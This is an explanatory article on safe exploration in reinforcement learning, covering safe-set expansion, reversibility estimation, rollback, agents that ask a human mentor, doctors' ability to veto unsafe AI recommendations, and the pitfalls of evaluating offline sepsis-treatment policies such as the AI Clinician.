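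### Safe, reachable and returnable

The agent can use a less demanding calculation if it already knows where each move leads and is unsure only about which states are dangerous. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) start the agent in a small set of states known to be safe and enlarge the set step by step. A new state must meet three conditions to be added.

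The agent must judge whether a state is safe before going there. To make this possible, Turchetta and colleagues assume that safety changes gradually from place to place. Suppose a state needs a safety value of at least 2, the agent is confident that its current location has a value of at least 5, and the value cannot change by more than 1 per metre. It can then conclude that every state within three metres is safe. The agent's confidence comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses measurements to predict values elsewhere and estimates how far off each prediction might be.

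The state must also be reachable in one move from the trusted set and returnable, meaning that the agent can get back to the trusted set through safe states only. The program finds the returnable states by working backwards. It marks the safe states from which one move leads to the trusted set, then those from which one move leads to a marked state, and continues until it finds no more. To enlarge the trusted set efficiently, the agent considers the trusted states where a measurement might add new states to the set, and travels to the one it is least sure about.

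This approach labels states, which Moldovan and Abbeel had argued against. It can do so because its moves have fixed, known outcomes. If a state has a safe route home, that route works every time, however often the state is visited. In the rope-bridge example, the risk built up because each crossing carried a new chance of failure.

Turchetta and colleagues also used Martian terrain, an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. Their agent explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach. They removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the requirement to return, the agent quickly reached a state with no safe path onward. Without the safety requirement, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted a dangerous move. An agent that chose its measurements without trying to enlarge the trusted set stayed safe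 but covered only a small part of the area.

Fixed outcomes are a strong assumption for a machine on sand or ice. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to moves with random results, such as those of a rover that skids. In their grid version, a state counts as returnable only if the agent is guaranteed to get back without leaving safe ground, however it skids. They tested variants of the method in simulation and on a real robot arm that handled unfamiliar objects. The agent still needs to know the probability of each outcome and start from a safe set.

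Other recent work has made the calculations faster. With a Gaussian process, ten times as many measurements can require a thousand times as much computation. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which can be updated with a constant amount of computation. On a Martian grid of 40 by 40 squares, exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for an older Gaussian-process method. The new method never entered unsafe terrain, while the older one did so once. The paper also reports that the new method certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the older one, but the grid has only 1,600 squares, so it is unclear what these numbers represent.

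### Learning from the order of events

Many agents have no map and no model of what their actions do. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes estimating reversibility from recorded experience. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. In recordings of a glass that falls from a table and shatters, the glass is always on the table before it is on the floor. A ball bounces back up, so in two moments picked at random, either position may come first.

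A neural network learns to identify irreversible actions from pairs of observations. The program shuffles two observations from the same recording and trains the network to predict which came first. Nobody has to label any action as reversible, because the recording shows their order. If the network is confident that one state comes before another, the program treats the step between them as irreversible.

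Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that an action's score, the probability that the original state comes after the action's result, is always at least half the probability that the agent's current policy would return to that state. A score of 0.1 therefore means at most a 20% chance of returning. However, the current policy may not be trying to return, and the score gives a much weaker guarantee about whether any policy could. If the current policy takes every available action at least 10% of the time, the guaranteed minimum score for an action that can be undone in three steps is only 0.0005. A low score may therefore mean only that the way back is long or that the agent rarely takes it.

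The agent can use the scores in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration lowers the reward for steps that seem irreversible, so the agent may still take them if the benefit is large enough. Reversibility-aware control blocks such steps, and the policy proposes actions until one passes.

The control method kept a pole balanced on a moving cart for 50,000 steps, the maximum, even though the policy proposing the actions chose at random. Two standard learning algorithms, DQN and M-DQN, managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent had to cross a field without stepping on the grass, because stepping on it would spoil it permanently. With the control method, the agent learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass during training, although it learned more slowly.

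In the pole task, the final agent behaved safely from its first step, as Ferret says, but the network had already learned from recordings of a random policy, which lasted only 20 steps on average before the pole fell or the cart left the track. The network for the grass task also learned from a random policy. The failures happened at this earlier stage and did no harm because the pole and the grass were simulated.

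Blocking every irreversible action can also make a task impossible. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that roughly half the levels require at least one, for instance because a box belongs next to a wall. An agent with the penalty solved virtually all the levels, whereas a perfect filter would have made about half of them unsolvable. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that an irreversible step can be welcome if it permanently removes a risk. An agent can't tell from the order of events whether a permanent change is good or bad.

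### Rollback and what it requires

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, criticise this approach on four grounds. The network learns from the agent's own behaviour, so its estimates may reflect the agent's habits rather than how the world works. It compares only events close together in time, so it can miss a return path that takes many steps. The method applies a single threshold to every situation, and it cannot undo a bad move once the agent has made one.

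They replaced the network with a simple count. After each action, the program checks whether the agent returns to the state it left within a set number of steps. A running average of these results estimates each action's chance of return, and the program penalizes actions with a low chance. If an action turns out much worse than expected, a rollback rule puts the agent back in the previous state.

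The experiments provide good evidence for rollback but none for the reversibility estimate. In a small grid world with a cliff, using rollback and the reversibility penalty together reduced falls from 2.2 per episode under ordinary Q-learning to 0.004. In a simulated taxi task, the combination reduced illegal pick-ups and drop-offs from 110 per episode to 0.07. But when Sorstkins and colleagues tested the parts separately, rollback alone prevented just as many falls and earned a slightly better score. The penalty alone did worse than ordinary Q-learning, with 2.4 falls per episode.

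They are also weak evidence that the agent learned to behave safely. In the taxi task, the program rolled back about 111 moves per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions that ordinary Q-learning took. The agent seems to have kept attempting illegal actions at much the same rate while the program undid them.

Rollback in this form needs a simulator or another system that can restore a saved state, such as a database. The program can decide to cancel an action only after the agent has taken it and observed the result, so rollback can't recover a rover that has driven off a cliff. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback is realistic in simulated grids but can be difficult in real systems. In effect, it is a hard reset after a single step instead of at the end of an episode.

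### What someone has to know beforehand

The methods that prevent the first accident rely on facts that someone supplied before the agent moved. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had the height map from orbit. As Roderick and colleagues point out, it also had a rule for predicting each move's result from visible features. Seeing the height of one square therefore gave the rover information about every move into or out of it. Without the rule, it could have discovered that a slope was too steep only by failing to climb it, when it might already have been stuck in a crater.

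The method of Turchetta and colleagues requires a safe place to start, knowledge of where every move leads, and a limit on how suddenly safety can change. If that limit is wrong, the agent may certify a dangerous state as safe, such as a narrow crevasse in otherwise smooth ground. Their proof did not fully cover their own test, because they used less cautious settings than it requires. They also had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and useful exploration. This was harmless because the test ran on a digital map, but on a real planet a bad setting could mean losing the rover.

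Roderick and colleagues tried to reduce how much the agent must know beforehand, but accepted that with no prior knowledge it could not guarantee that even its first step was safe. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The agent does not know in advance what its actions will do, but it is given a measure of how much the results of one action can differ from those of another. If the difference is small enough, it can apply what it learns from a harmless action to a dangerous one.

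This guarantee covers all of training and allows for random outcomes. But someone has to supply the measure of similarity, a safe set to start from and a list of immediately dangerous actions. If the high rope sways in the wind and the practice rope does not, a measure that treats them as identical would let the agent step onto the high rope after practising only on a steady one.

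## Asking a human before a step that may be final

Roderick and colleagues' tightrope walker can practise safely only because someone has judged that the low rope is similar enough to the high one. An agent without such knowledge can find out whether a step is safe only by taking it or by asking. Plaut and colleagues argue that the agent should ask. No learning method can make an agent safe on its own if errors are irreparable and it knows nothing in advance, so they give it a human mentor.

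### Heaven or Hell

Their argument starts from what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). If an algorithm chooses the left-hand action with probability p, the agent ends up in Hell with probability p when Hell is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no algorithm can guarantee better odds than a coin toss. More computing power does not help, because the agent's data are the same in both cases until it has chosen.

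A third action that keeps the agent in place would not solve the problem. The agent could avoid Hell by standing still, but it would give up Heaven, and it would have to know beforehand that standing still was safe.

Researchers most often avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error. A less obvious form of this assumption is to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. An agent trapped in a state where all actions are equally bad performs perfectly by that measure.

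### Curiosity that ends in destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this lenient standard is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from its current position, in any environment that a computer program could describe. They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent has lost any recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction, which in the real world would be a severe loss of ability.

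The proof rests on the "Try Everything" lemma. An agent that has jumped from a height ten times without managing to fly still can't exclude a world in which the eleventh jump brings the maximum reward forever. If it stopped jumping, it would fail to be optimal in that world, so it has to keep trying this and every other course of action. If each attempt carries even a small fixed chance of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving approaches zero as the attempts continue.

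The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also applies only to agents that treat every computable world as a real possibility. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability may stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an agent starts out 50% sure that a certain action will never produce a reward. After the action fails once at step 100, the agent is 99% sure, and trying again is no longer worth the reward it would have to give up. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable. Their result is therefore a reason not to demand eventual perfection in every possible world, but it does not prove that all exploration is fatal.

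The agent Mentee has the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. It never explores by itself. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with the amount it expects to learn. Since it has only a finite amount to learn, this probability falls towards zero.

In a test on a grid of 100 squares, each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues note that the safety proof covers only Mentee's exploration, so it could still enter a fatal state while acting on a mistaken belief.

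### When occasional questions are too few

A mentor does not help much if each answer applies to only one situation. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose each situation is a point on a line divided into 10,000 sections. One of two actions is right in each section, and knowing which one doesn't help predict the right action in any other section. A million situations arrive at random, and the agent asks 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. About 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. If the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess is only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is still less than 1 in 50,000.

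The mentor's behaviour must therefore follow a rule simple enough to learn from examples. Specifically, the agent must know a family of possible rules that includes the mentor's, and the family's complexity must be finite by a standard measure.

### What the theorem guarantees

With that condition in place, Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as its mentor while needing less and less help. They measure success by regret, the difference between the total reward the mentor would expect and the total the agent expects when both start from the same state:

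regret = expected total reward of the mentor − expected total reward of the agent

Each total covers T time steps, spent in the states that the mentor's or agent's own actions lead to. If the mentor goes to Heaven, which gives 1 point per step, and the agent goes to Hell, which gives none, the regret over 1,000 steps is 999.

The agent also needs to be able to apply an answer to similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor gave an answer in situation s′, following it in situation s may be worse than following the mentor's answer for s, but only by a limited amount:

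loss ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a constant. They give the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the measure of distance has to put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far its present situation is from those it has already asked about.

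At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent compares its current situation with earlier ones that were unfamiliar enough to make it ask the mentor, and where the mentor chose that same action. If none is close enough, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The agent also asks some questions at random to give the learning algorithm data to improve on.

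Plaut and colleagues built up the proof in three stages, or reductions:

1. They start with a standard algorithm that sees the mentor's answer after every step, and show that it can still learn from occasional random questions, though it makes more mistakes.
2. They add the rule about unfamiliar situations. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the rule makes each one cheap, because the agent acts alone only near a case where the mentor chose the same action. The agent's total risk of catastrophe then comes close to the mentor's.
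3. They show that this agent also earns nearly as much reward. It could fall behind by choosing worse actions than the mentor would or by drifting into worse states. The second stage covers every kind of catastrophe that fits the similarity assumption, including such a drift, so both losses stay small.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, so their averages per step approach zero. An agent with a 1% chance of going to Hell on its first step would violate the theorem, because its expected regret would be about 0.01 × T, which grows in proportion to time. The chance of an early, permanent mistake must therefore shrink as T grows. The agent achieves this by planning for the length of the run. If the run is longer, it asks more questions in total and tolerates less unfamiliarity before asking.

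### The cost of a complicated world

The bound on both quantities grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the dimension of the state space, the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. With one dimension the exponent is 3/4, and it approaches 1 as the number rises. An exponent of 1 would mean asking at a constant rate forever. The table leaves out the constant factors in the bound, so it shows only how quickly the problem worsens.

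| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a run of 1 million | Length of run needed to reduce the share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² steps |
| 23 | 75% | 10⁴⁸ steps |

The last row matches the simulated pusher, whose state is a list of 23 numbers. The number of questions grows because the agent has to cover the whole space with them, and the number of points needed multiplies with each added dimension. These are worst-case upper bounds, so an agent might need far fewer questions in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

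Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Part of it requires a lot of computation, and it assumes that the agent can observe its situation completely. It also needs a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to recognizing unfamiliar situations perfectly, still an open problem. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it cannot become more careful after a near miss, as a person might after food poisoning.

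Finally, the agent is only as safe as its mentor. If the mentor's decisions would kill 5% of patients, an agent could satisfy the theorem with a similar death rate. Plaut and colleagues therefore suggest in the earlier paper that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) tries to relax this dependence by letting the learner correct a fallible expert's answers. It proves that the loss from learning when to ask and how to correct the answers grows roughly with the square root of time. But the proof assumes a limit on the loss in any one round and concerns the average over many rounds, so the result suits a learner that can survive its mistakes.

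### A robot that calls for help

Robotics researchers have built simpler systems that decide when to ask. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, short for "proactive agent interventions". PAINT trains a classifier, a program that estimates whether the present state is reversible, and requests help when the estimate falls below 0.5. Leave No Trace, by contrast, requests a hard reset after its reset policy has failed. PAINT also gives irreversible states a lower reward than any the task can give, so the agent learns to avoid them.

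The classifier needs a small number of examples labelled by a person. Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck until someone intervenes, so any recording has a reversible part, sometimes followed by an irreversible part. To find the boundary, the person labels the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. For a recording of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels. The person gives them when resetting the scene, so nobody has to watch the robot in between.

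Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Irreversible event | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | One every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug on a table | Dropping it outside a marked area | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | Landing on its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed about one reset every 25,000 steps, far fewer than Leave No Trace or the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues. In the maze, earlier safe-learning methods needed a label for each of the 200,000 states visited. These were good results for 2022, but Xie and colleagues did not test PAINT on a real robot.

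PAINT is "proactive" in that the robot calls a person before the person notices a problem, but it calls only once it already appears to be stuck. The classifier learns to recognize stuck states from earlier accidents, so if a new kind of accident happens late in training, it may classify the state as reversible and delay the call. People therefore don't have to watch the robot, but the method does not prevent the first fall. A patient would need an agent that asks before it acts, as the agent in the theorem does.

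### Doctors as the safeguard

The proofs assume that a mentor answers reliably before the agent acts. They also assume that the mentor chooses the action, whereas a doctor in a hospital is more likely to approve or veto an action that the machine has proposed. Cohen and colleagues think such a veto is better if the mentor can recognise every danger, because it interferes less with the agent. However, a mentor may avoid a dangerous course of action only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and then fail to recognise the danger when a machine proposes it.

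Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how well doctors do this. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The AI Clinician, a system trained on hospital records, recommends doses of both treatments.

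After choosing doses, the doctors saw a recommendation on a screen and could revise their choice. The researchers then asked whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both treatments. Across all the doctors, there were 228 trials, 76 of them unsafe. The doctors had heard that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it on new patients.

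The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives the first figure as 92% because it also counts cases where a doctor didn't stop an unsafe recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the recommendation. Even at 92%, about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations got through. If each unsafe recommendation had an independent 8% chance of getting through, doctors would stop all of the first ten only 43% of the time.

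Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the doctors, recorded 37% more glances at the screen when the advice was unsafe. But the doctors did not look more at the system's explanations or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the recommendation. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted it.

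The true detection rate may well be lower than 83%. Festor and colleagues invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, which they acknowledge could have inflated the result. The doctors had no other patients and no time pressure. They also made only one decision per patient, so the study could not show whether they would notice a series of slightly wrong doses.

Doctors seem to do worse when errors are less obvious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports that 19 surgeons accepted 61% of incorrect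 suggestions about where to cut and 77% of correct ones.

Training and changes in procedure have not reliably solved the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose chatbot gave answers with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than the others. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system helped 48 doctors classify heart sounds while its accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Only 12.5% of the doctors volunteered that the system had got worse. In the final stage, doctors who had to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

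Doctors may also have legal reasons to defer to AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

These studies test doctors as reviewers, so they do not directly refute a design in which the machine asks an open question and follows the answer. That design would keep the machine's suggestion from influencing the doctor, but it would not supply the single, consistent mentor that the theorem assumes. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study prescribed widely different doses for the same patient before seeing any advice, so an agent that asked whoever was on duty would receive conflicting answers. As the agent learned the common cases, a larger share of its questions would concern rare ones, where the doctor is likely to be less certain too.

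The theorem also assumes that the agent can wait for each answer, but a patient's condition may change in the meantime. Festor and colleagues allowed seven minutes per patient. At that rate, one doctor would need about 3,700 hours, or around two working years, to answer the roughly 32,000 questions in the table's easiest case. That case has only one dimension, and a real patient's condition has far more. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded decisions could spare the mentor many of these questions.

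## Learning from past patients and simulated ones

Hospital records already contain a vast number of doctors' decisions that could answer the questions an agent might ask. One American intensive-care database covers more than 3.3 million admissions. It also records what happened to each patient afterwards, which a mentor at the bedside cannot know in advance. An agent that learns from such records, or from simulated patients, does not experiment on real people, so it can do no irreversible harm during training. If a simulated patient dies, the simulation can be restarted. The difficulty is judging, after training, whether the new policy is safe to use before any patient has been treated with it.

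### How an agent learns without acting

In Leave No Trace, the reset policy learned partly from actions that the forward policy had chosen. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns entirely from other people's decisions. It can still estimate Q-values from the recorded steps in much the same way.

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, the sepsis system behind Festor and colleagues' experiment with intensive-care doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). They built it from the records of 17,083 admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston. They divided up to 72 hours of data per patient into four-hour blocks, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted similar blocks into 750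 groups, each of which became a state. Two more states represented death and discharge.

The actions were doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues divided each into five levels, from none to very high, which gave 25 combinations. They assigned a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

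The program next counted how often each combination of doses led from one state to another. If doctors had given a certain combination 50 times in some state, and the patient had moved to a particular healthier state 20 of those times, the model assigned that move a probability of 40%. With these probabilities, a computer can calculate which doses have the highest expected reward in every state. The program ignored any combination that doctors had used fewer than five times in a state.

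Limits like this are important because an offline agent can't discover its mistakes. An ordinary agent that overrates an untried action will eventually take it, get a poor result and lower its estimate. An offline agent never gets that correction, and since it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick ones it has overrated. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for actions missing from the records.

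Yan and colleagues argue that keeping to familiar treatments is not enough, because a series of them can still lead to a patient state unlike any in the data. Their program therefore also rejects policies that are likely to reach such states. The states it allows resemble the trusted set that Turchetta and colleagues' agent explored in a simulation of Mars, except that the boundary comes from what doctors have done before. Using past sepsis records, Yan and colleagues estimate that their program would reduce mortality by 78% compared with doctors' decisions, but no patient received the treatments it chose.

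The AI Clinician's main result was an estimate too. Komorowski and colleagues tested the system on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of the doctors' decisions at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. If the discount on later rewards is ignored, these values correspond to survival rates of about 78% and 92%. The system recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system would still need testing in clinical trials.

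### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform using data from a different policy. The AI Clinician's score came from a version of importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen.

With a single decision, the method is simple. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20 of 100 similar patients, and 15 of those 20 survived. To evaluate a policy that always gives the high dose, the program counts each of the 20 as five patients, because doctors chose that dose only a fifth of the time. The estimate is 75 survivors per 100. With several decisions, a patient's weight is the product of one ratio for each:

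weight = product over all decisions of (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action ÷ probability that doctors take it)

Most treatment policies are fixed, meaning they recommend exactly one action in each state. Such a policy gives every other action zero probability, so a single disagreement with the doctors removes a patient from the calculation. Suppose a fixed policy agrees with the doctors with probability 0.3 at each of ten decisions, independently. The chance that a patient's treatment followed the policy throughout is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Among 10,000 recorded patients, the expected number of such patients is about 0.06. It would take roughly 170,000 patients to expect one, and that patient would have a weight of about 170,000.

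Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action the remaining 1%. Every patient then has a nonzero weight, but if the other 24 combinations share the 1% equally, each disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have. The researchers also divided by the average weight, which keeps the estimate within a sensible range. Neither step adds information about patients who received the recommended treatment, and the result can still depend on very few of them.

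Statisticians describe this problem with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) report an effective sample size of only a few dozen for a sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients. The number is larger when the new policy is close to what doctors already do. They conclude that learning from records will be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, including Komorowski, co-wrote the guidelines.

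### When a helpful treatment looks harmful

A larger database would reduce the sampling problem but not hidden confounding, which occurs when something missing from the records affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of fluids for sepsis. Doctors may give fluids earlier to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die anyway, so early fluids can appear to cause deaths.

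A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. In it, early fluids lower the death rate among both severely ill and less ill patients.

| Patients | Deaths with early fluids | Deaths with later fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Overall, patients who received early fluids died almost twice as often. If the records include severity, the program can compare patients who were equally sick and find the benefit. But if doctors judged severity by eye and didn't record it, the program has only the totals in the bottom row. Importance weighting cannot correct for this, because in the records all 200 patients appear to have had the same 50% chance of getting early fluids. An agent trained on these records would learn to delay fluids, and a million more patients of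 the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting the error.

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) points to a sign that this happens in real studies, which is that some evaluations of sepsis policies have also given a policy of using no drugs at all a high score relative to current practice. If an evaluation method favours leaving sepsis untreated, a high score from it is weak evidence that any other policy is good.

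### What the AI Clinician expected to happen

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and the same Boston database. They looked for patients for whom it recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results, and compared its predictions with the medical notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors and were gently removing excess fluid. The rebuilt system recommended restarting both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs. In most of its simulations, she then left intensive care while still on vasopressors. Doctors would normally take a patient off these drugs and watch for problems before discharge.

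The recommendation depended on six patients in her state who had received that combination of doses, all of whom had survived. Of the 161 patients who had received the most common treatment, 148 (92%) had survived. The model made no allowance for sample size, so it rated the rare treatment higher. But if the true survival rate were 92% under both treatments, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived.

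Ji and colleagues found similar cases when they examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended doses. On average, each recommendation relied on 6.4 observations, compared with 154.5 for the most common treatment. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 99 of these states, while the system recommended them in 87, often in large doses. A small sample can easily have an unusually high survival rate by luck, and an agent that looks for the highest average will often find such samples. The minimum of five uses was too low to prevent this.

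The other patient had advanced lung cancer and died of respiratory failure. The system's states did not include the cancer. In every simulation, it predicted that the patient would survive with little fluid and few vasopressors, although neither treatment could have done much about the tumour.

Ji and colleagues traced some of these errors to how the data had been prepared. The program cut off long records after 20 blocks and treated the patient as having left, so the model predicted that very sick patients might leave at any moment. Among simulated patients who survived, 53% were on vasopressors when they left, compared with 5% in the training records. The researchers caution that two cases do not prove a fundamental fault, and most of these problems could be fixed. Still, the original evaluation had given the system a high score without revealing these problems.

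The position paper *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The algorithms' performance varied considerably with the evaluation measure and the definition of states, actions and rewards. In some cases, random policies scored better than the learned ones.

### Testing the tests

Researchers can't use sepsis records to determine which evaluation method is right, because nobody knows how the patients would have done under another policy. With simulated patients, they can estimate a policy's performance from records, then check the estimate by running the policy on new simulated patients. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) did this in *EpiCare* with eight invented diseases. Each has hidden stages, symptoms that only partly reveal them, and 16 possible treatments.

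In one study, several algorithms learned treatment policies from simulated clinical trials with 131,072 patients per disease. Four of the policies did better than a simulated doctor who followed standard care. When the algorithms had less data, the first policy to outperform the doctor needed 2,048 patients, close to the 2,876 in the largest real trial of this type.

The evaluation methods did much worse. Hargrave and colleagues tried five that are common in medical research, including the weighted importance sampling used for the AI Clinician. For the four successful policies, the typical error ranged from 11 to 113 points, depending on the method and the policy. In one disease for which they reported detailed scores, all four policies scored between 71 and 79, so even the smallest typical error was larger than the difference between the best and worst policies. The methods were reasonably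 accurate only for two policies that mostly copied the treatments in the data, which fits Gottesman and colleagues' warning about new treatments.

The source of the data also made a large difference, and the algorithms learned better from trials than from a doctor's records. In the simulated trials, treatments were chosen partly at random. When Hargrave and colleagues used records from the simulated doctor, the score of one standard algorithm, DQN, fell from 77 to −60, and that of conservative Q-learning fell from 79 to 54. The doctor made better decisions than the trials did but tried fewer alternatives, so the records contained less information about what else might work. Hospital records are more like the doctor's records than the trial data.

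Hargrave and colleagues expect real medicine to be harder than their invented diseases, but they tested only one family of simulations and not every evaluation method. Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a program to predict a policy's total reward without importance weights, did better in one later test. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found its predictions fairly accurate for simulated diabetes patients as long as the data kept their original timing.

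Most studies divide the records into equal blocks of time, as Komorowski and colleagues did, which can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 1:00 and raises the insulin dose at 1:20. If both events fall in the same block, and the program pairs each block's actions with the previous block's measurements, the high reading appears to come after the increase in insulin. In intensive-care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of cases where a measurement and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block.

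With four-hour blocks, every policy Frost and colleagues trained treated the simulated patients worse than the policy that had produced the data. With two-hour or four-hour blocks, fitted Q-evaluation predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so it repeated the error. Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 medical studies of offline learning and found that 43 had resampled their data in some way. Of the 50, only three had tested a policy in a trial on people, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 had relied entirely on records.

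### Vasopressin for septic shock

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) published the most prominent recent study of this kind, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), in the medical journal JAMA. It used the records of 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. All had septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, and were receiving norepinephrine, the standard first drug for raising blood pressure. The agent had to decide every hour whether to add a second drug, vasopressin.

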